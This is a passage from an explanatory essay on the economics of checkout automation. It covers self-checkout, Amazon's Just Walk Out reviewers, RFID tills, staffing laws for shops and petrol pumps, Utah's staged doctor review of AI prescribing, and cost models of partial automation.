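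Counting all three minutes is a sensible way to measure how much work the shopper does, but it overstates what the shopper gives up, because a customer at a staffed till spends two minutes standing there anyway. If waiting is as unpleasant as scanning, the shopper's loss depends on the total time spent queuing and checking out. On these numbers, self-checkout benefits the shop and the shopper, taken together, if it shortens the wait in the queue by more than about 50 seconds.

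The benefits may still go to different people. A shopper in Virginia told Fortune (2023) that she should get a 5% discount for doing the work. On a $20 basket, that would be $1, more than four times what the shop in this example saves on wages.

### Shorter queues and smaller baskets

Self-checkout can shorten queues even though shoppers scan more slowly than cashiers. Six machines can serve 120 people an hour at three minutes each, while one cashier can serve 30 at two minutes each. The machines also take up less room than six staffed lanes, and a shop can keep them all open at quiet times without paying six cashiers.

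Self-checkouts suit small baskets best. RetailDetail reports that in the Leicester study they handled 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales, so the average self-checkout basket was worth about three fifths as much as one at a staffed till. Someone buying a sandwich and a drink has little to scan and, without the machines, might have to wait behind a family's weekly shop. Shoppers with long baskets also have more chances to make a mistake. Beck's data on handheld scanners implied a 60% chance of at least one error with 50 items, and almost 90% with 100.

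The 54% reflects what shops offer as well as what shoppers prefer. ECR Retail Loss takes it to mean that shoppers now prefer self-checkout, and many surely do. But supermarkets in the Los Angeles study had quotas for the share of customers who used the machines, and one cashier said that managers deliberately let queues grow at the staffed tills until people gave up on them. Elderly customers there were often hard to persuade, and slowed the line when they did try the machines. To measure preference, a researcher would need to see what people chose when both queues were short.

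Managers also argue that the machines free staff for other work. One told Data & Society that someone who would have been on a till could now help elsewhere in the shop. Some workers agree. A cashier at a petrol-station shop told Moradi and colleagues that self-checkout gave her time to make drinks and stock shelves. At a health-food shop, the company cut the budget for staffing tills, but nobody lost hours because the shop had never been able to hire enough people to use the full budget.

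Other cashiers have had their hours cut, including one quoted by Brookings who works at a shop with eight machines. Brookings calls self-checkout a "so-so" technology, Acemoglu and Restrepo's term for one that replaces workers without making production much more efficient. At a staffed till, a manager can also learn what customers failed to find. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Santiago Gallino, of the Wharton business school, thinks self-checkout loses that contact completely, a loss that the shop's accounts may not show.

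### Retailers that changed course

Dollar General, an American discount chain, cut back on self-checkout the most. It used AI to analyse hundreds of thousands of self-checkout purchases and find the shops with the most theft and scanning mistakes, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2024 its chief executive, Todd Vasos, announced plans to convert the machines in about 9,000 shops to staffed tills, and more shops followed. Those that kept self-checkout would limit it to purchases of five items or fewer. Vasos said the company wanted more personal contact with customers and less shrink (stock lost to theft, damage or error).

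Two years later, the company's quarterly gross margin had risen by about 105 basis points, mostly because shrink had fallen by about 80, according to MarketBeat's *Dollar General Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). But the chain had also reduced its stock and paid for more hours of labour, changes that the retail analyst Neil Saunders credits in Grocery Dive. Theft was falling elsewhere too. Shoplifting incidents at American retailers fell by 12.4% in 2025, according to the National Retail Federation (2026), and Everseen reports that Target's shrink had returned to its pre-pandemic level by early 2026. Some of Dollar General's improvement would therefore probably have happened even if it had kept all its self-checkout machines.

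Target kept self-checkout but restricted it. In 2023 it tested a limit of ten items to reduce waiting times, and in March 2024 extended the limit to most of its shops. Fortune reported in December 2023 that Walmart had removed machines from some shops while adding more overall. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, removed self-checkout from all but two of its shops in 2023, after customers complained that the machines were slow, unreliable and impersonal. Booths sells itself on service, so its customers are paying partly for conversation with a cashier.

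These decisions had different causes and don't amount to a general retreat. TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026) reports that about a third of surveyed retailers planned to invest in self-checkout in 2026, far fewer than the year before. But a shop can stop buying machines because it already has enough, and 96% of the American food retailers in a survey for 2021 already offered self-checkout. Gallino expects self-checkout to stay, with some retailers choosing more carefully where and when to use it.

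### Cashiers' jobs

The number of American cashiers kept rising for years after self-checkout arrived. Mateescu and Elish compared this with cash machines, which let each bank branch employ fewer tellers while banks opened more branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since recorded a decline, from about 3.6 million cashiers in 2019 to 3.3 million in 2023, when it projected a further fall of about 10% by 2032.

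The bureau names both self-checkout and online shopping as causes. People who order groceries online don't use a checkout, so the number of cashiers might have fallen even without self-checkout. The pandemic makes the causes harder to separate. Shops installed more self-checkouts partly because they couldn't find enough workers, and in those shops the machines may have filled vacancies rather than replacing workers.

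A count of jobs also misses changes in hours. Supermarkets were shifting towards part-time staff long before self-checkout, and the machines make this easier because a manager can open another one when a queue forms instead of keeping a cashier on shift. A shop can also employ fewer people without dismissing anyone. One supermarket in the Los Angeles study had a staff turnover of 75%, so it could have cut its workforce quickly by not replacing those who left. The manager of a small shop on a military base told Moradi and colleagues that he had asked for a replacement when one of his three employees retired, but the company installed a self-checkout instead.

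## Shops without checkouts: removing the scan and adding reviewers

At a self-checkout, shoppers still have to scan each item. Amazon tried to remove that step with Just Walk Out, a system of cameras and sensors that detects what each shopper has taken. The clothing chain Uniqlo and the sports retailer Decathlon removed it by putting radio tags on their goods, so a till can read a whole basket at once.

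### How Amazon's cameras draw up a bill

Amazon opened its first Go convenience shop to the public in 2018. A shopper presents a means of payment at the gate, takes goods off the shelves and leaves. According to Amazon, the system gives each shopper a temporary number at the gate and links it to the payment card. Ceiling cameras follow the shopper, and software detects when a hand touches a product on a shelf, identifies the product and adds it to a virtual basket, or removes it if the shopper puts it back. Weight sensors in the shelves help with small things such as chewing gum and lipstick, which the cameras can easily miss. When the shopper leaves, the system charges the card.

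Much of the difficulty is in working out what a shopper's hand is doing. Chris Broaddus, an Amazon scientist, says in an account of Amazon's test laboratory that the software has to tell whether a shopper is picking up a product, putting it back or just rummaging. Ordinary cases are easy, but there are many kinds of rare ones, so Amazon generated videos of imaginary shoppers to train the software on events the company had seldom filmed.

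The software also estimates how likely it is to be right about each purchase. Dilip Kumar, one of the inventors, told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, that a person may verify what happened if this estimate falls below a threshold. Staff also study cases close to the threshold and check a small sample of videos for accuracy, because the system "can't audit itself". People therefore handle exceptions and check the software's work. Their third job, labelling video to train the software, improves later purchases but isn't needed to complete the current one.

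### The dispute over the reviewers

In May 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that a team in India labelled images and videos for Amazon's Just Walk Out system and double-checked some transactions. The team had over 1,000 members in mid-2022. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, a summary of the report, the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, while Amazon's target was 20 to 50.

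Few people noticed the reviewers until April 2024, when Amazon said it would remove Just Walk Out from its larger American grocery shops. The story then spread online, and in some versions the workers in India were watching shoppers live. Amazon (2024) replied that its staff label and annotate shopping data but do not watch live video to generate receipts. Jon Jenkins, the vice president in charge, said in Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024) that the team had "way less than 1,000" people and helped to check receipts in a small percentage of cases.

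Kumar told Del Rey that staff had annotated a large share of early purchases in the big shops, but that they did this to train the software, not while it was producing receipts. He said 700 in 1,000 "sounds high" but would not say what share of receipts people reviewed.

The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggested. In both, people in India label videos and validate some purchases. The accounts differ on the size of the team and on how many of the 700 reviews Amazon needed to bill customers correctly. Amazon could settle that by publishing its review rate, but has not.

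### Labour per purchase

The amount of work also depends on how long a review takes, which neither side has disclosed. The table assumes two minutes per review and 2,000 working hours a year for a full-time reviewer. It applies each rate to the 17.7 million purchases that Just Walk Out handled in a year, a figure from VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*.

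| Review rate | Reviews per 1,000 purchases | Reviewer time per purchase | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information's figure for mid-2022 | 700 | 84 seconds | 207 |
| Upper end of Amazon's target | 50 | 6 seconds | 15 |
| Lower end of Amazon's target | 20 | 2.4 seconds | 6 |

The cashier in the earlier hypothetical shop spent 120 seconds on each customer. If Amazon needed all 700 reviews for billing, Just Walk Out had replaced a cashier with someone elsewhere who did 70% as much work. If most of the reviews were for training, as Amazon says, they were closer to an investment, because their cost per purchase falls as the trained software handles more sales. Billing each customer might then take only a few seconds of human work.

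The review rate also depends on basket size. If the software had a 3% chance of flagging each item, independently of the others, it would flag 6% of purchases with two items but 70% of those with 40. The average purchase in VendingMarketWatch's figures has 2.1 items, while the early purchases Kumar described came from large grocery shops. Amazon could therefore have cut its review rate from 700 to near its target by moving to smaller shops, even if the software had not improved.

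Unlike self-checkout, Just Walk Out does not require shoppers to scan their items. At a hospital cafeteria in Florida, the average trip fell from 25 minutes to 3, according to Amazon's *How Just Walk Out technology delivers frictionless shopping experiences*. But shoppers see no total before leaving and have to look up their receipt online by location and date, as Amazon's *Frequently asked questions* explains. A shopper who is charged for a sandwich they put back therefore won't notice unless they check the receipt. If the system fails to charge for a sandwich they took, they have little reason to report it.

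### Amazon closes its shops but keeps selling the system

In April 2024 Amazon removed Just Walk Out from 28 Amazon Fresh supermarkets and two Whole Foods shops in the United States. It instead offered customers the Dash Cart, a trolley with a scanner, a scale and a screen, which Axios described as basically "a self-checkout register on wheels". Shoppers who used it went back to scanning their own items.

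Kumar said that people doing a large grocery shop wanted to see a running total and whether their coupons had worked. The carts were also cheaper, because a shop needs only enough for its shoppers, while cameras and sensors have to cover the whole floor however few people come. Amazon was also changing the layout and product range of its Fresh shops, which would have meant retraining the camera system. According to Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024), outside experts suggested that the system was not improving fast enough to be cost-effective.

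In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its remaining 15 Go and 57 Fresh shops, Fortune (2026) reported. Go had reached as many as 28 shops by early 2023, according to Wayt's *Amazon Learns Tech Isn’t Everything in Retail Stores*. Amazon said it had not yet created "a truly distinctive customer experience with the right economic model" for large-scale expansion. It planned to convert some sites to Whole Foods and put more money into that chain and into delivery. Retail analyst Neil Saunders said neither format had offered shoppers anything clearly different, according to Axios' *Amazon closing Fresh and Go stores as it expands Whole Foods* (2026).

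The closure of the Fresh shops is weak evidence against the cameras, because Amazon had already removed the cameras from the American shops. The Go shops are a better test, since Amazon designed them around Just Walk Out. But a convenience shop can also fail because of its rent, location or food, and Amazon has not said how much each of these mattered.

Meanwhile, Amazon kept selling the system to others. It was in about 140 outside locations in April 2024, more than 360 by January 2026 and more than 375 by mid-2026. Amazon also uses it in over 40 of its own warehouse break rooms. In September a college in Washington state got a Just Walk Out shop, according to VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026). Large retailers have been harder to persuade. In 2023 The Information reported that Amazon had not yet installed the system in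 any large shop it did not own.

Most of the outside locations are in stadiums, airports, hospitals and universities, where people are in a hurry and buy only a few things. Some are open when a staffed shop would be closed. The University of Dayton turned a campus shop that was open 14 hours a day into one that never closes and is unstaffed part of the time. The added hours account for 34% of shopping sessions, so the system partly provides a service that nobody was paid to provide before. Employees still restock the shelves and help customers.

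Installation has also become cheaper, although the pace is unclear. Anthony Leggett of Amazon said in Chain Store Age's *Amazon expands features, deployment of Just Walk Out* that deployment costs had fallen by more than half in 18 months. VendingMarketWatch reports that they have fallen by that much since 2018.

### A radio tag on every garment

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a chip with a small antenna. The tags at these tills have no battery, so the reader's radio signal powers the chip, which replies with its identification number. Decathlon's *RFID* (2021) gives a range of up to a metre and a reading time of hundredths of a second, even through a box. Unlike a barcode, a tag doesn't have to face the scanner, so it can be anywhere in a pile. Its number also belongs to one item, whereas a barcode usually identifies only the type of product, so a till can tell two identical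 shirts from one shirt read twice.

Uniqlo shoppers put their goods in a bin at the till, which lists the items and totals the bill, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Uniqlo’s Automates Store Checkout with RFID Chips*. They still pay and pack, but nobody scans. Uniqlo's parent company, Fast Retailing, says this halved waiting times at the checkout, according to Warehouse Automation's *Uniqlo’s Parent Company Bets Big on Tiny RFID Chips*. Decathlon told Chain Store Age that customers used to queue for up to 20 minutes and now spend less than a minute paying. This exaggerates the change because it compares the longest queues with the time spent at the till. The same interview reports a 20% improvement in checkout efficiency.

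Much of the remaining work happens in the factory. Decathlon's suppliers attach the tags during manufacture, and workers at its distribution centres tag goods from other brands that arrive without them, according to Cisper's *Decathlon uses Tageos RFID labels to identify millions of items worldwide*. Someone also has to link each tag's number to the right product in a database. But a factory worker can tag many identical shirts in a row, while a cashier handles a different mix of items for each customer. Uniqlo puts the chip inside the price tag, which the shirt needed anyway, so it adds very little work per shirt.

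McKinsey's *RFID's renaissance in retail* estimated several years ago that an RFID tag cost about four cents, 80% less than a decade earlier. At the $13.58 an hour used earlier for American cashiers, four cents pays for less than 11 seconds of work. A cashier can usually scan a shirt faster than that, so the tags would be hard to justify by savings at the till alone.

Retailers also use the tags to count stock without handling each item. McKinsey reports that the accuracy of stock records improved by more than 25%. When Inside Retail asked Fast Retailing's chief information officer, Takahiro Tambara, about cost, he pointed to the tags' role in the whole supply chain and said the key was to control all of it, from production to the shops.

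Groceries are harder to tag than clothes for several reasons:

- Four cents is 0.2% of the price of a $20 shirt but 4% of the price of a $1 tin of tomatoes. Tagging a 40-item grocery basket would cost $1.60.
- Metal reflects radio waves and water absorbs them, so tins and drinks are harder to read than cotton.
- Loose apples have no price tag to put a chip in.
- Uniqlo sells its own brand and can require its factories to tag everything. A supermarket would have to persuade thousands of suppliers, many of which would gain little from it.

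Amazon's food shops mainly use cameras, while Just Walk Out shops that sell clothing and fan merchandise use RFID tags, which readers detect at the exit. It would be hard to tell a folded medium T-shirt from a large one on camera, but the tags identify the size.

Uniqlo still has staff at its checkouts. Some employees help customers there and others work to prevent theft, according to The Business of Fashion.

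### Handling varied goods or standardising them

Just Walk Out uses cameras and software, with some human help, to identify goods without modifying them. RFID standardises the goods before they reach the shop, as Dishcraft did with its plates. As a shop gets busier, the cost of the cameras stays about the same, but the cost of the tags rises with each extra item.

Suppose the cameras and sensors in a small shop cost $20,000 a year, each customer buys two items, and a review takes two minutes at $13.58 an hour. The costs per purchase would be:

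| Purchases per day | Cameras, 50 reviews per 1,000 | Cameras, 700 reviews per 1,000 | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 43 cents | 72 cents | 8 cents |
| 720 | 10 cents | 39 cents | 8 cents |
| 2,000 | 5 cents | 34 cents | 8 cents |

The first row uses roughly the average volume of Amazon's outside locations, and the second matches the hypothetical self-checkout shop. With few reviews, the cameras become cheaper than tags at about 950 purchases a day. With 700 reviews per 1,000, they never become cheaper, because the reviews alone cost 32 cents. The equipment price is a guess. The sums also leave out the tag readers, the work of attaching tags, and the fact that reviewers in India probably earn much less than American cashiers. Including any of these would favour the cameras.

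Better software reduces the number of uncertain purchases, and auditing it does not have to take more work as sales grow. A random sample of about 9,500 receipts is enough to measure an error rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, whether the shops make a million sales or a hundred million. This audit would not correct errors in receipts outside the sample, and Amazon would need new samples as shops and products changed.

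Tags have no such economy of scale in use, though manufacturing them in bulk may make them cheaper. But the till needs no training to recognise a new product. Once a jacket has a tag and a database entry, the till can identify it on its first day in the shop.

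## Laws that keep a person beside the machine

Better cameras or cheaper tags could leave checkout staff with nothing to do, but the law in some places would still require shops to employ them. Age limits on alcohol already keep an attendant at the self-checkout, and newer laws also set the number of staff. Similar rules have kept attendants at petrol pumps since the 1940s, and Utah now requires doctors to check an AI system that prescribes acne treatments.

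### One staffed lane for every three machines

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is the first state law in the US to cap self-checkout lanes, according to Pluribus News' *Rhode Island is first state to cap self-checkout lanes at grocery stores*. It applies to any business that earns most of its gross income from groceries. Legal Newsline takes this to include Walmart and Target, but that depends on whether each company earns more than half of its gross income from groceries.

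Long Beach, California, has had its own ordinance since September 2025. The two laws use the same ratio but count different things:

| | Rhode Island | Long Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Shops covered | Grocery stores | Grocery stores and drugstores |
| For every three machines | One staffed lane open | One employee watching |
| Minimum staffed lanes | One that meets federal disability law | One |
| Other duties for whoever watches the machines | None | None |
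| Limit on items at self-checkout | None | 15 |

The trade news site Payments Dive (2026) gave Rhode Island's ratio as one worker for every three machines, but that is the Long Beach rule. Rhode Island's rule does not require anyone to watch the machines. Its ratio counts only machines in use, so a shop can also comply by switching some off. The ratio does not apply before 8 a.m. or after 8 p.m., or during a declared emergency or severe weather alert.

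In Rhode Island, a first violation brings a written warning. After that, the daily fine is four hours' pay at the shop's highest hourly rate for a checkout clerk, up to $500. Keeping one more lane open from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. takes 12 hours' pay, so the fine is about a third of the cost of complying. A shop that still has not complied 30 days after receiving notice faces the state's law on deceptive trade practices, which is probably the more serious threat.

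The ratio matters most to small shops. The hypothetical shop with 60 customers an hour needed either two cashiers or six machines and one attendant. To keep all six machines open in Rhode Island, it would need two cashiers as well as the attendant, one more employee than it had before the machines. With three machines, one cashier and one attendant, it would be back to two employees and save nothing on wages. A shop with 240 customers an hour would still save, because 12 machines, four cashiers and two attendants could do the work of eight cashiers. Long Beach would require four attendants for those 12 machines.

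The Rhode Island law defines self-service checkout as a process in which shoppers scan, bag and pay without help. In a shop that uses Just Walk Out, shoppers don't scan anything, so the ratio may not apply. A supermarket might avoid the rule by automating more of the checkout.

### What the shops in Long Beach did

Long Beach adopted its ordinance to improve public safety and reduce theft, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2025). Kiosk Marketplace reports that petty theft rose by 16% between 2023 and 2024. CalChamber's *Long Beach Adopts Self-Checkout Staffing Ordinance* reports that the ordinance also keeps alcohol, tobacco and goods with anti-theft devices out of self-checkout. The ordinance lets members of the public sue over violations.

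Besides the ten shops that closed their self-checkout lanes, three others in the city's survey restricted theirs. Donegan reports that managers and company representatives told the city that customers now faced longer queues, and that some retailers said they would consider the rules before opening more shops there. They found the 15-item limit awkward because individually counted produce and container deposits can each add a line to the bill. The Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed the ordinance, complained that the city ignored all its recommendations, including a 150-day delay, according to LAist.

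Unions see the same results as a success. Labour representatives told the city that their members had lighter workloads and service and safety had improved. Smith, an official at the union that sponsored the ordinance, told LAist that understaffed machines led to theft and left customers who needed help frustrated. Valarie Lawson, who sponsored the Rhode Island bill, made a similar case for workers who have to cover the machines on top of their other duties.

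The closures are solid evidence that the ordinance changed what shops do, though they don't show which part of it mattered most. For example, a manager might have accepted the extra attendant but not the risk of a lawsuit. The city's memo summarises opinions and does not measure theft, queues or hours worked, so it can't show whether the shops hired more cashiers or let customers wait longer.

In 2018 the National Federation of the Blind sued Walmart because blind customers could not use its self-checkout machines without help. A staffed lane gives those customers another way to pay, but the federation wanted machines they could use by themselves.

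### The attendant at the petrol pump

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. Oregon followed in 1951. In 2018 it allowed self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, according to a study described in Marginal Revolution's *Poor New Jersey the benefits of self-service gasoline* (2022). In 2023 it extended self-service to the whole state, but stations in the more populous counties must still staff at least half of their pumps.

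Fuel pumps are much the same in every state, so these laws determine whether customers or attendants operate them. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, used census records from 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992 to estimate how much work this involves. Where the law allowed self-service, about 70% of pumps were self-service over the period. Where the law banned it, under 5% were, and some of those may have belonged to exempt stations or been reporting errors.

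The census gave each station's total number of employees, which included mechanics and shop staff. To separate out the attendants, Basker and colleagues looked at how employment varied with the amount of petrol sold at each kind of pump, allowing for whether the station had a shop or did repairs. They assumed that a customer buys 10.5 gallons and takes four minutes, and that an attendant works 34 hours a week. An attendant who was never idle and served one car at a time could then sell 278,460 gallons a year. The number of attendants that a station needs is

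attendants = α × *G*/278,460

where *G* is the number of gallons sold in a year and α adjusts for idle time and for how much of each sale the attendant handles. In their preferred estimate, α is 1.579 for full service. Their figures imply about 1.22 for self-service, where somebody still has to take payment. A station that sells 700,000 gallons a year therefore needs about four attendants with full service and three with self-service.

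Drivers now do the fourth attendant's work. Sales per attendant rise by a third, so standard measures show a large productivity gain even though no machine has taken over any of the work. In other versions of the estimate, drivers take on between about a sixth and a half of the attendants' work. Stations that switched to self-service may also have differed from the rest in ways the records don't show.

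Unlike shoppers at a self-checkout, these drivers received a discount. Switching a pump that sold 92,600 gallons a year to self-service saved the station about $1,680 in wages, or 1.8 cents a gallon, in 1992 dollars. Full service cost drivers roughly 6 to 12 cents a gallon more than self-service. Basker and colleagues suggest that stations were charging extra to customers who wanted full service, which would make the discount larger than the wages saved.

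Their data end in 1992, when few pumps took cards. Drivers can now pay at the pump with no employee nearby, so a ban on self-service probably preserves more work per gallon than it did then. Other laws require an employee on site but don't require that employee to pump the fuel. Michigan required self-service stations to have at least one attendant on duty, mainly to supervise. By 2015, four Spanish regions required an employee to be present during opening hours, after employers, unions and consumers had campaigned against unstaffed stations.

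### A doctor who checks less over time

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from a list of approved treatments. It prescribes only creams and other topical products, only to adults, and not for severe acne.

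In the first stage, a doctor must approve every prescription for 100 patients before it goes out. This is the only stage in which the doctor is a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards, every day. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a sample once a week.

If the daily reviews cover every prescription, the doctor's workload falls only after the first two stages. At three minutes per review, the 600 patients in those stages take 30 hours of a doctor's time, while a 10% sample afterward would take an average of 18 seconds per patient. The difference matters to Nolla because a single three-minute review costs $6 if a doctor costs $120 an hour, and its service starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

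Another Utah pilot sets pass marks. Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, needs doctors to agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A doctor reviews the first group before the pharmacy receives the prescription and the second group afterwards, and monthly random checks follow.

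These marks are demanding. The first allows four disagreements, and the second nine. A system that doctors would agree with 96% of the time in the long run would have about a 3% chance of passing the first stage. At 99% agreement, it would have about a 90% chance of passing the first stage but slightly less than a 50% chance of passing the second. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. That rate might fall short of Legion's marks, but choosing a new treatment leaves more room for disagreement than renewing an old one.

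Agreement is also an imperfect test. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may approve it without thinking the case through, and Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of doctors overseeing its pilot. In a stricter test, outside doctors would choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

Doctors may keep checking an AI's work for longer than a company hopes. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, began its Utah pilot in January 2026. In five months of results, clinicians mostly agreed with its AI, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. But after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a clinician authorises every request, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the next phase, clinicians would check a 10% sample of cases.

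Rhode Island's ratio has no comparable stages. A shop whose machines caught every missed scan would need as many staffed lanes as the shop with the worst losses in the state, until legislators changed the law. But the rule is easy to enforce, because any customer can count the open lanes. Costa Mesa, another Californian city, has partly combined the two approaches. Its staffing rules took effect in April 2026, and the council will review their effects in 2027, according to the city's *Self-Checkout Ordinance*.

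### Safety, accountability, access and jobs

Safety is the best reason to keep a doctor involved, at least at first. When Utah approved Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that even a refill requires somebody to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The board also complained that nobody had consulted it. Nolla did work with the board before launching.

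A trial of a few hundred patients can reveal common mistakes but will often miss rare ones. If one prescription in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 90% chance of no cases among the first 100 patients and a 55% chance of none among the first 600. Limiting Nolla to mild acne and topical treatments probably protects patients from rare harms more than the early reviews do.

The safety case is weaker for self-checkout. The shop bears most of the loss from missed scans and theft, so it already has a reason to pay for an attendant if that would prevent enough of them. A city can still object if a shop saves on staff while its employees face angry thieves and the police answer the calls. To test that objection, Long Beach would need figures for theft and violence at self-checkouts, since a citywide rise in petty theft could have many causes. Drivers in most states have pumped their own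 petrol for decades, so if this were seriously dangerous, those states should have more fires or injuries than New Jersey.

Accountability does not necessarily require a person to approve each decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by its AI. An injured patient can therefore sue the company, though that helps little if it cannot pay. A doctor who signs a prescription could also lose their licence. Utah can suspend only its own rules, so federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether an AI may prescribe.

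Access can be a reason for or against requiring a person. Somebody who cannot use a touchscreen needs a cashier, but one staffed lane may be enough however many machines the shop has. Rhode Island's separate requirement for an accessible lane addresses this need more directly than the ratio does. Federal law already requires petrol stations to help disabled drivers on request at the self-service price, unless only one employee is on duty. In medicine, requiring a doctor can keep people from treatment. Utah's AI office says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and Nolla's chief executive argues that its patients would otherwise face long waits or go untreated.

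Lawmakers who want to protect jobs have no reason to loosen a law as the machine improves, because a better machine puts more jobs at risk. But a staffing ratio protects jobs only if employers cannot easily avoid it. The shops in Long Beach could switch off their machines and let the queues grow, whereas a New Jersey petrol station has to employ somebody to pump or stop selling petrol. If the estimate that one attendant in four owes the job to the ban on self-service still holds, the ban raises the number of attendants by about a third, and drivers pay at least part of the added wages through the price of petrol.

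## Why it can pay to stop short of full automation

New Jersey petrol stations employ attendants because state law requires it. Firms under no such law may still keep people on a task, because a machine that could handle every case would cost more than the wages it saved. How many cases they leave to people depends on how much work there is and how fast the machine's price rises as it improves.

### The last few cases cost the most

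A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why. A firm has *N* cases a year, such as invoices to enter or parts to inspect, and pays *w* for each one that a person handles. It can buy a machine that handles most cases and passes a share *e* to people. Wages then come to *wNe*. The machine costs *k*/*e*, where *k* reflects how expensive the technology is, so a machine that passes on half as many cases costs twice as much. The firm's total cost is

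*wNe* + *k*/*e*

As the firm buys a better machine and *e* falls, it saves wages at a rate of *wN* and pays more for the machine at a rate of *k*/*e*². The total is lowest where these are equal, which gives

*e* = √(*k*/(*wN*))

With *k* = 100, the cheapest arrangements are:

| Cost of doing everything by hand (*wN*) | Share of cases people keep | Wages | Machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 100 | None | 100 |
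| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

In the first row, the formula gives *e* = 1, so the firm would pay 100 for a machine that handles no cases and does better without one. A machine starts to save money when *wN* passes 400, or four times *k*. At that point the firm would spend 200 on a machine that handles half the cases and 200 on wages for the rest.

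People always have some work in this model, because the machine's price grows without limit as *e* approaches zero. As the number of cases grows, people handle a smaller share of them but do more work in total. Between the second and third rows, the number of cases grows a hundredfold and the wage bill tenfold.

The result depends heavily on how steep the cost curve is. If the machine cost *k*/*e*³, people would keep 13% of cases in the third row instead of 1%. If it cost *k*/√*e*, they would keep about 0.14%.

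### Tolerating some mistakes

A machine can take over a task completely if nobody has to fix its failures. A robot vacuum misses some dust, but its owner seldom sweeps up after it because the next run will probably pick up the rest.

Suppose the firm can leave a share *t* of cases unresolved or wrong. People handle only *e* − *t* of them, and the total cost becomes *wN*(*e* − *t*) + *k*/*e*. The best value of *e* is the same as before unless it is smaller than *t*. In that case, the firm buys a cheaper machine that fails on a share *t* of cases and employs nobody. Full automation is therefore cheapest once *wN* reaches *k*/*t*², if the task allows those failures.

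With *k* = 100, full automation pays for a firm that tolerates failures in 10% of cases once its work is worth 10,000. A firm that tolerates only 1% needs work worth 1,000,000, a hundred times as much for a standard ten times as strict. If that firm's work were worth only 10,000, a machine that met the standard alone would cost 10,000, as much as doing everything by hand. Buying a less reliable machine and keeping people on 9% of the cases would cost 1,900 in total.

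Most tasks already tolerate some errors, since the people who do them make mistakes. Researchers who estimate what firms could profitably automate therefore usually use human accuracy as the standard.

### A bakery too small for a camera

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) put prices on this choice for computer vision, software that interprets images. In one example, a small bakery might use a camera to spot spoiled ingredients. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a bakery with five bakers each earning $48,000 a year would save about $14,000 annually by automating this task.

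The software costs far more. Svanberg and colleagues took their engineering costs from a case study of a company's forecasting project, which cost $1.77 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. If the system lasts five years, the total is about $596,000 a year. Each baker's checking is worth $2,880, so the bakery would need about 207 bakers to break even, before counting interest, data or computing. A bare-bones system, with free data and a small engineering team, would break even at about 55 bakers. Svanberg and colleagues call the break-even size the "minimum viable scale".

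They made the same comparison for 414 visual tasks in American businesses outside farming. These tasks account for 1.6% of pay, and firms acting alone would save money by automating only 23% of that. Even with bare-bones systems, the share would rise only to 49%. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. But if a single system could do each task for the whole country, 88% of the visual work, measured by pay, would be profitable to automate.

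Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same team, explains that exponential falls in the cost of systems bring only linear gains in the share of tasks worth automating. This is because the tasks range from some that would not justify a system costing $1,000 to others that would justify one costing $100 million.

Svanberg and colleagues compared a person only with a system as accurate as a person, reasoning that a worse system could not replace anyone. Their comparison leaves out firms that use software for the easy cases and pay people to handle the rest.

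### Turning accuracy into labour saved

Two of the team, Neil Thompson and Martin Fleming, have since worked with others on a model that includes this third option. *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass's summary of recent MIT research, quotes Fleming as saying that partial automation is "pervasive" and that full automation is limited to relatively few tasks.

In this partial-automation model, a firm chooses how accurate to make its AI. To estimate the cost of accuracy, the researchers trained image classifiers with different numbers of categories, amounts of data and model sizes. The results followed what AI researchers call scaling laws, in which more data, more training or a larger model reduces errors, but by less with each increase.

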